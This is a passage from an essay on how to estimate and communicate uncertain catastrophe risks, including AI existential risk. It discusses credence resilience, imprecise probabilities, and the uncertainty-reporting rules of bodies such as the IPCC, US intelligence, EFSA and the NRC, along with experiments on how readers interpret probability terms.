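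Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% comes from varying his inputs, so its meaning depends on what his "low-end" and "high-end" inputs represent. For example, he gives 40% credence to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. The premise is either true or false, so it may have no true probability that an input of 20% could match. The 20% could be a sceptic's credence, or the credence Carlsmith might reach after more research. A sensitivity test shows how the total depends on such inputs, but readers still need to know whose credences they are.

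### How far more inquiry would move the estimate

Resilience is how little a credence is expected to change with more evidence or thought. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times and is 50% sure it will land heads has a very resilient credence. The same person might be 50% sure that it is before noon in a town they have never heard of, but a few seconds online would move that credence close to 0% or 100%.

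Gregory Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving a precise estimate along with its resilience, meaning how much it would be likely to change with more work. Someone who guesses a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan may round it to 10% or say "unlikely" to avoid sounding like an expert. Lewis would have them say 12% and add that five more hours of work would probably move the estimate by six percentage points. They could also give a range for what a panel of superforecasters would say.

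Rounding loses information, and the errors can compound when a risk model multiplies probabilities. If six factors are each 12% and an analyst rounds each to 10%, the product falls by two-thirds. When researchers rounded old forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points, superforecasters' scores got measurably worse, but other forecasters' scores did not. Cruder rounding harmed everyone's scores. Lewis thinks finer rounding harms ordinary forecasters' scores too, but by too little for the tests to detect.

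Resilience also has to obey a rule. If people expect to update sensibly, the average of their possible future credences must equal their present one:

present credence = Σ (chance of each finding) × (credence after that finding)

A person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone puts the probability of a catastrophe at 5% and expects a year of research to move their estimate to either 1% or 40%. They must think the chance of ending at 40% is about 10%, since 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1% is roughly 5%. If they thought the two results equally likely, their estimate should already be about 20%.

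The range also depends on how much inquiry it allows for. Anyone who learned for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would move to 0% or 100%, so with thorough enough inquiry, every credence in between has the same range, from 0% to 100%. Carlsmith makes a related point in a note about defining existential catastrophe. He finds it odd to have a 50% credence that one's own credence is above 90%, and thinks it makes more sense to have a 50% credence that six months of thought would take one above 90%.

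Carlsmith also reports that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations were salient to him. This variation is closer to measurement noise than to resilience, because a bad mood is not evidence about AI. Averaging estimates made on several days would reduce it. Still, an estimate that changes tenfold when different considerations come to mind will probably also change when somebody produces a new argument. Carlsmith's estimate did later rise to more than 10%, above that 1–10% range.

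This reading has the advantage that people can check it. If someone often predicts how far a week's work will move their estimates, we can compare the predictions with the actual changes. The comparison would show whether they know how settled their opinions are, but not whether those opinions are right, since a stubborn person can accurately predict that nothing will change their mind.

### Beliefs without a single number

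All of this assumes that the person has a definite credence at any moment. Some philosophers think that weak evidence does not justify one. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates their view before arguing against it. A stranger in the street takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems arbitrary to say that the next object is 54% likely to be toothpaste, and no amount of calculation would help.

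The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce are among those who would answer with an imprecise probability, such as 10% to 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the usual model. A person's belief is a set P of probability functions, which one can picture as a committee whose members each have precise credences. The belief about a claim X is the set of their answers:

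P(X) = {p(X) : p ∈ P}

When new evidence arrives, each member updates by the ordinary rule.

A set of probabilities can distinguish a coin known to be fair from one whose bias is completely unknown. For the fair coin, every probability of heads in the set is 50%, while for the other they range from 0% to 100%. A set can also explain a common pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If r, b and y are the three probabilities, the first choice requires r > b and the second requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r. No precise credences can justify both choices, but a set in which the probability of blue ranges from zero to two-thirds can, if the person dislikes unknown odds.

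Defenders of precise credences reply that resilience already captures the difference between the two coins. One toss hardly changes our credence about the familiar fair coin but may greatly change our credence about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but points out that the difference in resilience gives no reason to prefer betting on the fair coin.

Elga's objection concerns how people with imprecise credences should act. He offers two bets on a claim H, such as rain tomorrow, one straight after the other, and announces both in advance:

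- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5, so refusing both is a mistake whatever the weather. People with precise credences never refuse both, because Bet A is attractive below 60% and Bet B above 40%. But if someone's credence runs from 10% to 80%, some members of the committee favour each bet and others oppose it. If that makes each bet optional, the person may refuse both and miss out on a certain $5.

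One solution is to bet according to the midpoint, 45%, but a person who must value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45 might as well have a precise credence. Another is to require anyone who refuses Bet A to accept Bet B. Elga objects to this with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has refused Bet A, Bet B offers her the same gains and losses as it would if she had never been offered Bet A. He concludes that she cannot be rationally required to accept Bet B in the first case but free to refuse it in the second.

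Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make sensible sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also rejects the argument. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a particular rule against it, one that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler studied in 1989. The rule gives each action its lowest expected value across the set, and then picks the action for which this is highest:

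value of action a = min over p in P of Eₚ[u(a)]

The letter u stands for the value of the outcome, here in dollars. The table applies the rule to Elga's bets.

| Choice | Expected gain if H is 10% likely | Expected gain if H is 80% likely | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | $12.50 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Bet B only | −$7.50 | $10 | −$7.50 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Somebody who judges each bet alone refuses both, as Elga says. But if Sally looks ahead, she sees that after taking Bet A she will want Bet B, since it turns a possible loss into a certain gain, and that after refusing Bet A she will refuse Bet B too and end with nothing. She therefore takes both bets and collects the $5, without treating identical choices differently. Elga's argument is stronger against rules that permit anything some committee member favours, because those rules let her refuse both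 bets.

The worst-case rule can also lead someone to pay to avoid free, true information. Suppose Sally has no idea whether a claim X is true, so her credence in it runs from 0% to 100%. She is offered a bet that wins £15 if a fair coin has landed heads and loses £10 if it has landed tails. The bet is worth £2.50 on average, so she accepts. Now suppose that, before she bets, a friend who knows how the coin landed and whether X is true offers to tell her whether "the coin landed heads" and "X is true" are both right or both wrong, or whether only one is right. Either answer would tie her credence in heads to her credence in X, so it would spread from 50% to the whole range from 0% to 100%. Under the rule, she would then refuse the bet, so she would pay up to £2.50 not to hear the answer. Another paper by Bradley and Steele (abstract on PhilArchive) discusses this conflict between valuing free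 evidence and allowing imprecise belief.

People who decide how to give away money have taken up this dispute. If an action's effects are uncertain enough, it will look better than the alternative under some probabilities in the range and worse under others. One argument concludes from this that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action to another. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a July 2026 forum post that borrows Elga's title, dismisses the argument because it depends on imprecise credences.

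### One bet and the value of finding out

The difference between these views matters when someone has to act. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would cost £10 billion, and a safeguard that removes the risk costs £1.5 billion. The expected loss is £1 billion, so a buyer who goes by expected value would not buy the safeguard. The 10% might be a mixture of safe and dangerous cases, as in the examples we used against Froolow's headline figure.

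| What the 10% consists of | Fair price of a ticket that pays £1,000 if the disaster happens | Value of finding out which case holds | Does the worst-case rule buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every case | £100 | Nothing | No |
| Even chance of 9.9% or 10.1% | £100 | Nothing | No |
| Even chance of 1% or 19% | £100 | £200 million | Yes |
| 10% chance of 99.1%, otherwise 0.1% | £100 | £841 million | Yes |

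The value of a single bet depends only on the mean, so the ticket's price is the same in every row. The value of inquiry rises because an investigation could show that the risk is above 15%, which would make the safeguard worth buying. In the third row, there is an even chance of learning that the risk is 19%, and buying the safeguard would then save £400 million. A range is therefore useful to someone who decides by expected value, as long as the range describes what an investigation could reveal.

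The worst-case rule ignores the weights. In the last row it uses only the highest possible risk, so the rule requires buying the safeguard because of a possibility with a 10% weight, and would do so even if the weight were one in a million. The worst case can also be at the bottom of the range. For Elga's Bet B, which wins if H is true, it is the lowest probability of H. So for a government that fears both AI and the effects of restricting it, simply replacing "1% to 40%" with "40%" is not necessarily cautious.

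How the range is interpreted matters even more under this rule. If the 40% came from the most pessimistic person surveyed, that person would in effect make the decision. If it came from Carlsmith's high-end inputs, the decision would rest on a combination of inputs that he doesn't believe.

### The case against publishing the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard these probabilities, with or without a range. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use records of similar cases, as insurers do, but nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to use theory. Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts and use physics to estimate what a large one would do, but no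 comparable theory covers AI and the institutions that govern it. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

These judgements vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more, and the bottom quarter gave estimates too close to zero to see on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation that anybody might offer.

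They also doubt that a good record on other questions shows who is right. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart with a logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

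Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, the logarithmic score would probably distinguish them after about 100,000 questions, or after one or two thousand if every event had a true chance below 1%. Such a test would be difficult but possible. It would still not answer the stronger part of the objection, that skill at forecasting rare everyday events may not carry over to human extinction.

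Narayanan and Kapoor question the legitimacy of basing government policy on such forecasts, though they do not object to them in academic work or private decisions. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people reasons, and they can reasonably reject somebody else's guess. Putting a number on the guess can make it look like a measurement, and may not even communicate it well. For example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her figure was only 15%.

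The usual reply is that describing a risk in words involves the same guess and only hides it. Carlsmith gives numbers because he thinks they communicate his views better than a phrase such as "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. People who refuse to give a number still make a judgement when they act. A government that declines the £1.5 billion safeguard acts as if the risk were below 15%, unless it has some other reason to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimistic. That implies a threshold of around 0.015%, which shows their disagreement with her far more clearly than an adjective could.

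The reply shows that "significant risk" is no better grounded than 5%, which is a reason to publish the guess where people are arguing about the risk. But 5% may still be too unreliable to multiply by billions of lives in a cost-benefit calculation. Carlsmith would probably agree, since he does not think his premises are precise enough for real forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that fit a range of risk estimates and help on balance "even if the risk is negligible". They rule out restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also help if the risk is high. Requiring every policy to help even at the lowest estimate is the opposite of planning for the highest. Narayanan and Kapoor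 defend giving the low estimate this priority by putting the burden of proof on those who would limit freedom. That is a political principle, which someone could accept or reject whatever they thought of the forecasts.

How much the unreliability matters depends on the policy. If a measure is justified whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, at least three-quarters of the tournament's AI experts and more than half of its superforecasters gave figures that support it. If it is justified only above 5%, fewer than half of the experts and under a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures that high, so the decision depends on whom one believes. Even broad agreement would be weak support if, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, worried people are more likely to take up this kind of forecasting.

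## Rules for reporting uncertain risks, and how readers take them

Many official bodies have to report uncertain risks, and several have written rules for doing so, partly because words alone can hide large disagreements. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-bloc neighbours "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that issued the estimate, had meant a chance of about 65 percent. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

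The rules differ mainly on whether an assessor may give a number when the evidence is poor and what to do about uncertainty the number leaves out.

### Two scales at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current scales. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which a committee wrote for a workshop and the panel has not endorsed, still cites that note as the source for its confidence statements.

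Likelihood is a probability, expressed in words with fixed ranges. "Likely", for example, means 66–100%. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80% or any other figure. Earlier guidance had attached numbers to the confidence levels, but the 2010 note removed them.

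What authors may report depends on how much they know.

| What the authors know | What they may report |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous or its causes are poorly known | A description of the evidence and agreement, with no confidence level |
| Whether it is positive or negative, but not its size | A confidence level, if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | A confidence level, if possible |
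| A range | A probability for the range, if possible; otherwise a confidence level |
| The probability of an event | That probability, if confidence is high or very high |
| A full distribution | Its percentiles or a graph, if confidence is high or very high |

Authors therefore cannot assign a probability when the evidence is poor. Carlsmith's 5% would probably not qualify, because the evidence is limited and the experts disagree. The note also forbids using "about as likely as not", the middle of the scale, to express a lack of knowledge.

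Authors must still describe what they cannot quantify. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each finding and encourage authors to discuss unlikely outcomes with severe effects. If one finding depends on another, authors should judge the certainty of each separately. In a multiplicative risk model, that would mean reporting how well the evidence supports each conditional step, not only the product.

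The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change gives a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under a scenario with very high emissions. It adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out, because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets break up. It gives no probability for that larger rise. An engineer can still use the figure to check whether a sea wall could be raised later, but anyone calculating the expected damage has to supply the missing probability and may well set it to zero.

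Authors have had trouble keeping the two scales apart. Critics have complained that authors apply the system inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* (2020) examines three special reports and finds that the use of confidence terms, which had grown in earlier reports, continued to grow.

### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

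American intelligence analysts also separate likelihood from confidence, but they can give a probability without high confidence. Their rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* lists no replacement.

Analysts must choose a likelihood term from one of two sets of seven, with each term tied to a percentage range. They should not avoid a difficult judgement to reduce the chance of being wrong. If the sources are weak, they can say that their confidence in the judgement is low, but they must state the likelihood and the confidence in separate sentences. They should also name the causes of their uncertainty, explain how the judgement depends on their assumptions, and list developments that would change it. When a judgement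 differs from one published earlier, they must explain what new information or reasoning changed it. Carlsmith's note raising his estimate from 5% to more than 10%, without new factors, would not meet that standard.

The directive does not define the levels of confidence. National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written in 2019, reports that agencies used different criteria to assign them. All stressed the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them. Most reports seemed to be given "moderate" confidence. Stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence had confused senior readers, and the rule against doing so did not end the confusion.

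In the paper's example of a combination that makes no sense, analysts say Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow but have low confidence in this judgement. Analysts shouldn't be almost certain if their sources may well be wrong. "Almost no chance, with low confidence" has the same problem. Doubt about an argument that a risk is very small should usually raise the estimate of that risk, as Ord and his colleagues showed for particle colliders. It makes more sense to have low confidence in a probability near the middle of the scale, because new evidence might move it either way.

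### Regulators that ask for numbers

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, says in its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018) that assessors should always try to express uncertainty as a probability, even when they reached their conclusion by reasoning in words. Any well-defined conclusion answers a yes/no question, such as whether an additive damages the kidneys at normal doses, and a person can always have some degree of confidence in the answer.

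The probability does not have to be precise. Assessors can give a bound, for example that there is at most a 5% chance that people eat more than 2 milligrams of a substance a day. Bounds of this kind are useful in a product because they can be combined without knowing how the inputs are linked. If X has at most a 5% chance of exceeding a, and Y has at most a 5% chance of exceeding b, and both are positive, then:

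P(XY > ab) ≤ P(X > a) + P(Y > b) ≤ 10%

The product of several nonnegative inputs can exceed the product of their upper limits only if at least one input exceeds its own limit. With six inputs and a 1% chance of exceeding each limit, the chance that the product exceeds the six limits multiplied together is at most 6%, however strongly the inputs are correlated. This bound may be very loose.

Assessors then look for any uncertainty they could not include. EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* says the conclusion should include both the overall result for the uncertainties they quantified and a clear description of the rest. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) lists eight ways an EFSA assessment can express uncertainty, including calling the assessment inconclusive. EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments* presents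 the 2018 and 2019 documents as companions, the first for assessors and the second mainly for people who explain their work to the public.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also expects numbers. Its report NUREG-1855, revised in 2017, explains how reactor operators should treat uncertainty when they use a risk model to justify a change to a plant. It divides uncertainty into three kinds. For parameter uncertainty, operators assign probability distributions to the inputs, using judgement where data are sparse, and compare the mean result with the Commission's limits. They also have to allow for shared errors. If the failure rates of two identical valves are estimated from the same data, an error in the data affects both rates.

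Suppose each valve's failure probability has a mean of one in 1,000 and a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10. If the analyst draws the two values separately, the mean chance that both fail is one in a million. If the valves share one unknown value, it is:

E[X²] = E[X]² × e^(σ²) = 10⁻⁶ × e^1.96 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶

The correct figure is seven times higher, even if the valves fail independently once their shared failure probability is known.

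To deal with model uncertainty, operators replace each important assumption with a reasonable alternative and check whether the result still meets the limit. If the model leaves out a route to an accident, such as a fire or an earthquake, they can show that the route adds little risk, calculate a cautious bound for it, or restrict the proposed change so that it doesn't matter. The Commission relies on safety margins and several layers of protection against dangers that nobody has thought of, and does not expect anyone to quantify them. These rules address much of what the Lewis review criticized in the *Reactor Safety Study*, but they apply to decisions with a known limit. People estimating the risk of human extinction usually have no such limit to compare their estimates with.

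### The budget office's proposal

In 2006 the US Office of Management and Budget proposed a single standard for risk assessments by federal agencies. Agencies would have to give a range of plausible estimates for any numerical risk, and assessments with important effects on policy would have to highlight central, high and low figures. Where feasible, agencies would also have to provide a sensitivity analysis and a full distribution of the uncertainty. The National Academies' *Standards for Risk Assessment*, a chapter in a review of the proposal, agrees that single figures can mislead but finds the proposal's terms too vague to apply.

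The budget office defined a central estimate as the mean, as an average of estimates weighted by plausibility, or as whatever figure the assessor thought most representative. It also treated "central" and "expected" as synonyms. In the log-uniform version of the six-factor example, an assessor could have reported either the mean of 0.36% or the median of 0.1% as the central estimate. The proposal didn't define "plausible" either. The reviewers asked whether it might mean the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, and recommended more precise language.

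The reviewers were also suspicious of the phrase "where feasible", because an agency might demand more of studies whose results it disliked. They warned that analysts can often produce a full distribution, but it may not be accurate, and that averaging a plausible model with an implausible one is useless. The proposal did not mention dependence between inputs. The reviewers called this "a serious omission", since ignoring dependence can make an estimate much too high or much too low. But they thought it was too early to prescribe a method, because the techniques were still being developed.

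The National Academies committee recommended that the budget office withdraw the proposal, and in 2007 the office replaced it with a memorandum of general principles.

The chapter also describes a case that counts against withholding uncertain numbers. In 1969 NASA's office for crewed spaceflight began to develop numerical safety goals, but the agency did not adopt them. The stated reason was that managers treat numbers as absolute judgements, whatever warnings come with them. After the Challenger accident in 1986, it emerged that early estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure had been so high that publishing them would have threatened the whole space programme. NASA has since required analysts who report a risk to managers to state the overall uncertainty and its most important sources.

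The table compares the five sets of rules.

| Rules | Is a number allowed when evidence is poor? | Uncertainty left out of the number |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A probability normally requires high confidence | Authors describe the evidence, agreement and assumptions |
| US intelligence | Yes, with a separate statement of low confidence | Analysts explain gaps and what would change the judgement |
| EFSA | Yes, and assessors should try to give one | Assessors describe it beside the result |
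| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes, using judgement where data are thin | Operators test alternative assumptions and bound or exclude missing routes |
| 2006 budget office proposal | Yes, whenever possible | Agencies would have disclosed model uncertainty, but the proposal ignored dependence |

EFSA's approach seems best suited to catastrophes. The IPCC's rule prevents authors from presenting a guess as a finding, but it also leaves people who may have to act anyway without a probability. A guess with a clear description of what it leaves out is more useful to them than no probability, if they read the description.

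### What "very unlikely" means

Even the official scales give different meanings to the same words. The figures below are from the IPCC's note, the intelligence directive and EFSA's approximate probability scale.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 66–90% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 5–10% |
| Lowest term | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Almost impossible, 0–1% |

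An American intelligence analyst would call a 15% chance "very unlikely", while an IPCC author would call it "unlikely". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so any outcome that counts as "very unlikely" also counts as "unlikely".

None of the scales is much use for rare catastrophes. The intelligence directive has no term for a probability below 1%. The other two put one in 200 and one in a billion in the same band, although the first is five million times higher. EFSA's *for Assessors* page advises always giving the numerical range, because the numbers express the conclusion unambiguously. For a catastrophe, assessors would need a narrower range than the scale provides.

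The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers report risk estimates in words, numbers or both. The voluntary code helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, a category that includes losing control of a model. They may express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. The code's examples include a risk rated "moderate", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, and percentages combined with damage in euros.

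Under the code, developers should give more detail about their reasoning. They should explain the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, justify their safety margin and their decision that the risk is acceptable, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. But a developer could do all this without giving a probability of catastrophe.

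Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses such verbal ratings. In a 2025 report on the danger of sabotage by its models, it called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" and supported this with a written argument instead of a calculated probability. In its system cards, the reports a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, it rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in September 2026.

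Readers can tell from the change from "very low" to "low" that the assessment has worsened, but not by how much. If "very low" meant one in 100,000 and "low" meant one in 1,000, the risk would have risen a hundredfold. If they meant 1% and 2%, it would have doubled from a much higher starting point. Readers cannot look the words up in the official scales, because those scales rate likelihood, whereas "risk" often combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. To give the ratings a numerical meaning, the company would have to state a range for each word and the event and period it covers.

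A developer has reason to avoid giving a number. It may have good evidence that a model cannot do certain dangerous things and almost no evidence about how likely the model is to try, and a percentage could hide that difference. But the adjective "low" hides it too, and the company must have some idea of how much risk it would tolerate when it decides to release a model. It could at least say that "low" means, for example, below one in 1,000 over the model's period of use, and explain any change, as American intelligence analysts have to.

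### Experiments with IPCC phrases

David Budescu, a psychologist who studies judgement, and his colleagues tested whether readers understand the IPCC's terms as the panel intends. In a study published in 2009, more than 200 volunteers read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and gave the probability they thought each one conveyed. Some saw only the words, some could consult the panel's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range printed in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Readers' answers differed considerably from the official meanings even when they had the table. Printing the numbers in the sentence brought the answers closer to those meanings.

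The team repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in 2014. Each person read eight sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the intended probability. Most people put the probabilities closer to 50% than the panel did. Including numbers in the sentences again brought people's estimates closer to the official meanings, and also made them more similar across countries.

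An earlier study by the team, with a national sample of Americans, had found that adding numbers helped readers regardless of their political and environmental views, so the result is fairly robust. But the experiments count an answer as correct if it matches the panel's definition, and taking "likely" to mean 60% is also consistent with ordinary English. Some readers may also have reported their own beliefs about the climate rather than what they thought the authors meant.

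Readers who shift low probabilities towards 50% overestimate the danger. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 30%, that is three times the top of the intended range, which is 10%. The same reader might take "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 5%, which could be thousands of times too high for a collider accident.

Specialists also interpret phrases about time differently. In an old CIA survey of analysts and policy officers, 19% took "next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five. Readers could differ far more in how they interpret an estimate of a risk "in the coming decades", since the probability of a catastrophe depends directly on how long people are exposed to it.

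### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often fear that readers will distrust a figure given with a range. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020. Participants read short texts about measured quantities such as unemployment, migration, global temperature and the number of tigers in India. The texts gave a figure alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal caveat, such as a statement that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. In the last experiment, readers of the BBC News website saw different versions of an article about unemployment.

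People noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a numerical range or a verbal caveat. The range reduced their trust in the figure only slightly and generally had little effect on their trust in its source. The verbal caveat reduced both kinds of trust more. One possible reason is that readers told only that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" have to guess how wrong it might be. The experiments support giving the range when one is available, but they do not show that readers interpreted it correctly or made better decisions.

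In 2022, Claudia Schneider and colleagues, from the same research group, studied a different kind of uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence. In three experiments with 6,489 people, they gave participants information about a public-health measure and either labelled the quality of the evidence as high, low or uncertain, or gave no label. Labelling the evidence as high quality made little difference compared with no label. Labelling it as low or uncertain quality made people trust the information less and rely less on it in their decisions. Readers who see no label therefore seem to assume that the evidence is good. This is a strong reason to label weak evidence, although an agency that does so will be less persuasive than one that doesn't.

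In 2017 Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues asked people how likely different values were within ranges about climate change and radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses. People's prior attitudes influenced which values they thought more likely, but less so when the researchers showed how likely the values in between were than when they showed only the two ends of the range.

These findings apply only partly to catastrophe estimates. A range around an unemployment rate is narrow, comes from a survey, and concerns a quantity that people can imagine counting. A range from 1 in 14,700 to 1 in 68 spans a factor of more than 200 and describes a probability that nobody can measure, so readers may reasonably lose more trust in it than the Cambridge participants did in the figures they saw. The format may also matter much more for very small probabilities, since the Forecasting Research Institute's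 question about extinction showed that changing from percentages to "1 in X" can shift people's answers by a factor of 10,000.

The results on evidence quality are probably more relevant, because a careful author would usually have to describe the evidence for a catastrophe estimate as poor. Some readers will probably then ignore the estimate altogether. If they treat the risk as zero instead, they are replacing a weak estimate with one that has even less support, so they are not being more cautious about weak evidence.

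Researchers have found clearer benefits where people can learn from experience. In experiments that Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published in 2012, participants decided night after night whether to pay to salt roads. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the forecast temperature, and kept more trust in the forecasts when these were wrong. People cannot get this kind of repeated practice with human extinction. Hart and colleagues write that even in food safety, communicating uncertainty to non-scientists is under-researched, and they recommend testing how well laypeople understand probabilities based on judgement.

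### Anchoring on the lowest figure

In writing on AI risk, the worry has been that ranges make readers too calm. In the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where Carlsmith first presented his estimate, Rob Bensinger complained that people worried about AI tended to publish low-sounding numbers. One of his examples was a 2016 post in which Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, gave "transformative AI" within 20 years a probability of at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness.

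Bensinger understood why someone would give only a lower bound, which is easier to defend and may be enough to justify the action the writer wants. But he objected that readers do not learn what the writer believes and come away "anchored to the lowest number". The statement he was criticising gave two lower bounds and no upper one, so readers had nothing else to anchor on. His criticism is not evidence that readers would anchor on the bottom of a range that has both ends.

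Carlsmith replied that he too could see reasons to emphasise the high end and might revise the text to do so. But he wanted to keep his best guess separate from the question of what to prepare for, because an author can also mislead people by choosing high numbers out of caution. Talbot Page's rule likewise separates the probability of a danger from the harm of missing it.

Others have feared that readers will fix on the top of the range. A 1989 report, quoted in the National Academies chapter, warned that a wide range can make a disaster seem "possible" even when all the experts think it extremely unlikely. The experiment on climate change and radon suggests that both complaints may be right, because worried readers focus on the high end and sceptics on the low one. If so, moving the ends of the range will not help much. Stating a central figure, and how much of the distribution lies near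 each end, makes it harder for either group to pick the end it prefers.

### One estimate reported badly and well

The six-factor example can show how much a report has to include. Suppose that it concerns a laboratory accident, and that each of the six conditional probabilities has a log-uniform distribution from 10% to 100%. An analyst could write:

> The risk of catastrophe is very low. Our conservative estimate is 0.1%, with a range of 0.007% to 1.5%.

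The three numbers are correct results of the simulation, but readers can do little with them. They do not know what counts as a catastrophe or what period the estimate covers. They cannot tell that 0.1% is the median and that the mean is more than three times as high. "Conservative" could mean that the true risk is probably higher or probably lower. The range also depends on an assumption of independence that the analyst has not mentioned.

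A better version, with invented details, might read:

> We estimate a 0.36% chance, or about 1 in 280, that a pathogen will escape from a research laboratory between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2050 and cause a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people. This is the mean of our distribution, and the figure to use for expected losses. The median is 0.1%. We multiplied the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. Our specialists thought that each probability could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, and we gave equal weight to equal ratios within that range. The evidence for all six steps is weak, and we are equally unsure about each. In 100,000 random draws, with the six values drawn independently, 90% of the results lay between 1 in 14,700 and 1 in 68, and 8% were above 1%. If a single unknown makes all six values equal, the mean rises to 7.2% and the 90% interval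 runs from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 2. We expect the truth to lie between these two cases but have no data to show where. The estimate leaves out deliberate releases and infections that researchers catch while collecting samples in the wild, which would raise the total. We have also made no allowance for a mistake in our argument, which could move the estimate either way. If we learned that one step was certain to follow from the earlier ones, our estimate would rise to 0.91%. If we learned that its probability was 10%, the estimate would fall to 0.09%. Evidence that the same management failures affect several steps would also raise the estimate.

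Readers of this version can see that the range comes from varying the model's inputs, so they know which of the four meanings it has. They can also see how much the mean depends on assuming that the inputs are independent, since fully linked inputs would move it from the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" to "very unlikely". Authors probably couldn't publish either probability under the IPCC's rules, because the evidence is too weak for high confidence. EFSA's rules would allow the estimate, with the omitted routes described beside it.

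The experiments so far do not establish whether ordinary readers would understand five paragraphs better than two sentences, and many would read only the first line. A headline version should therefore keep the figures and conditions that make the largest difference:

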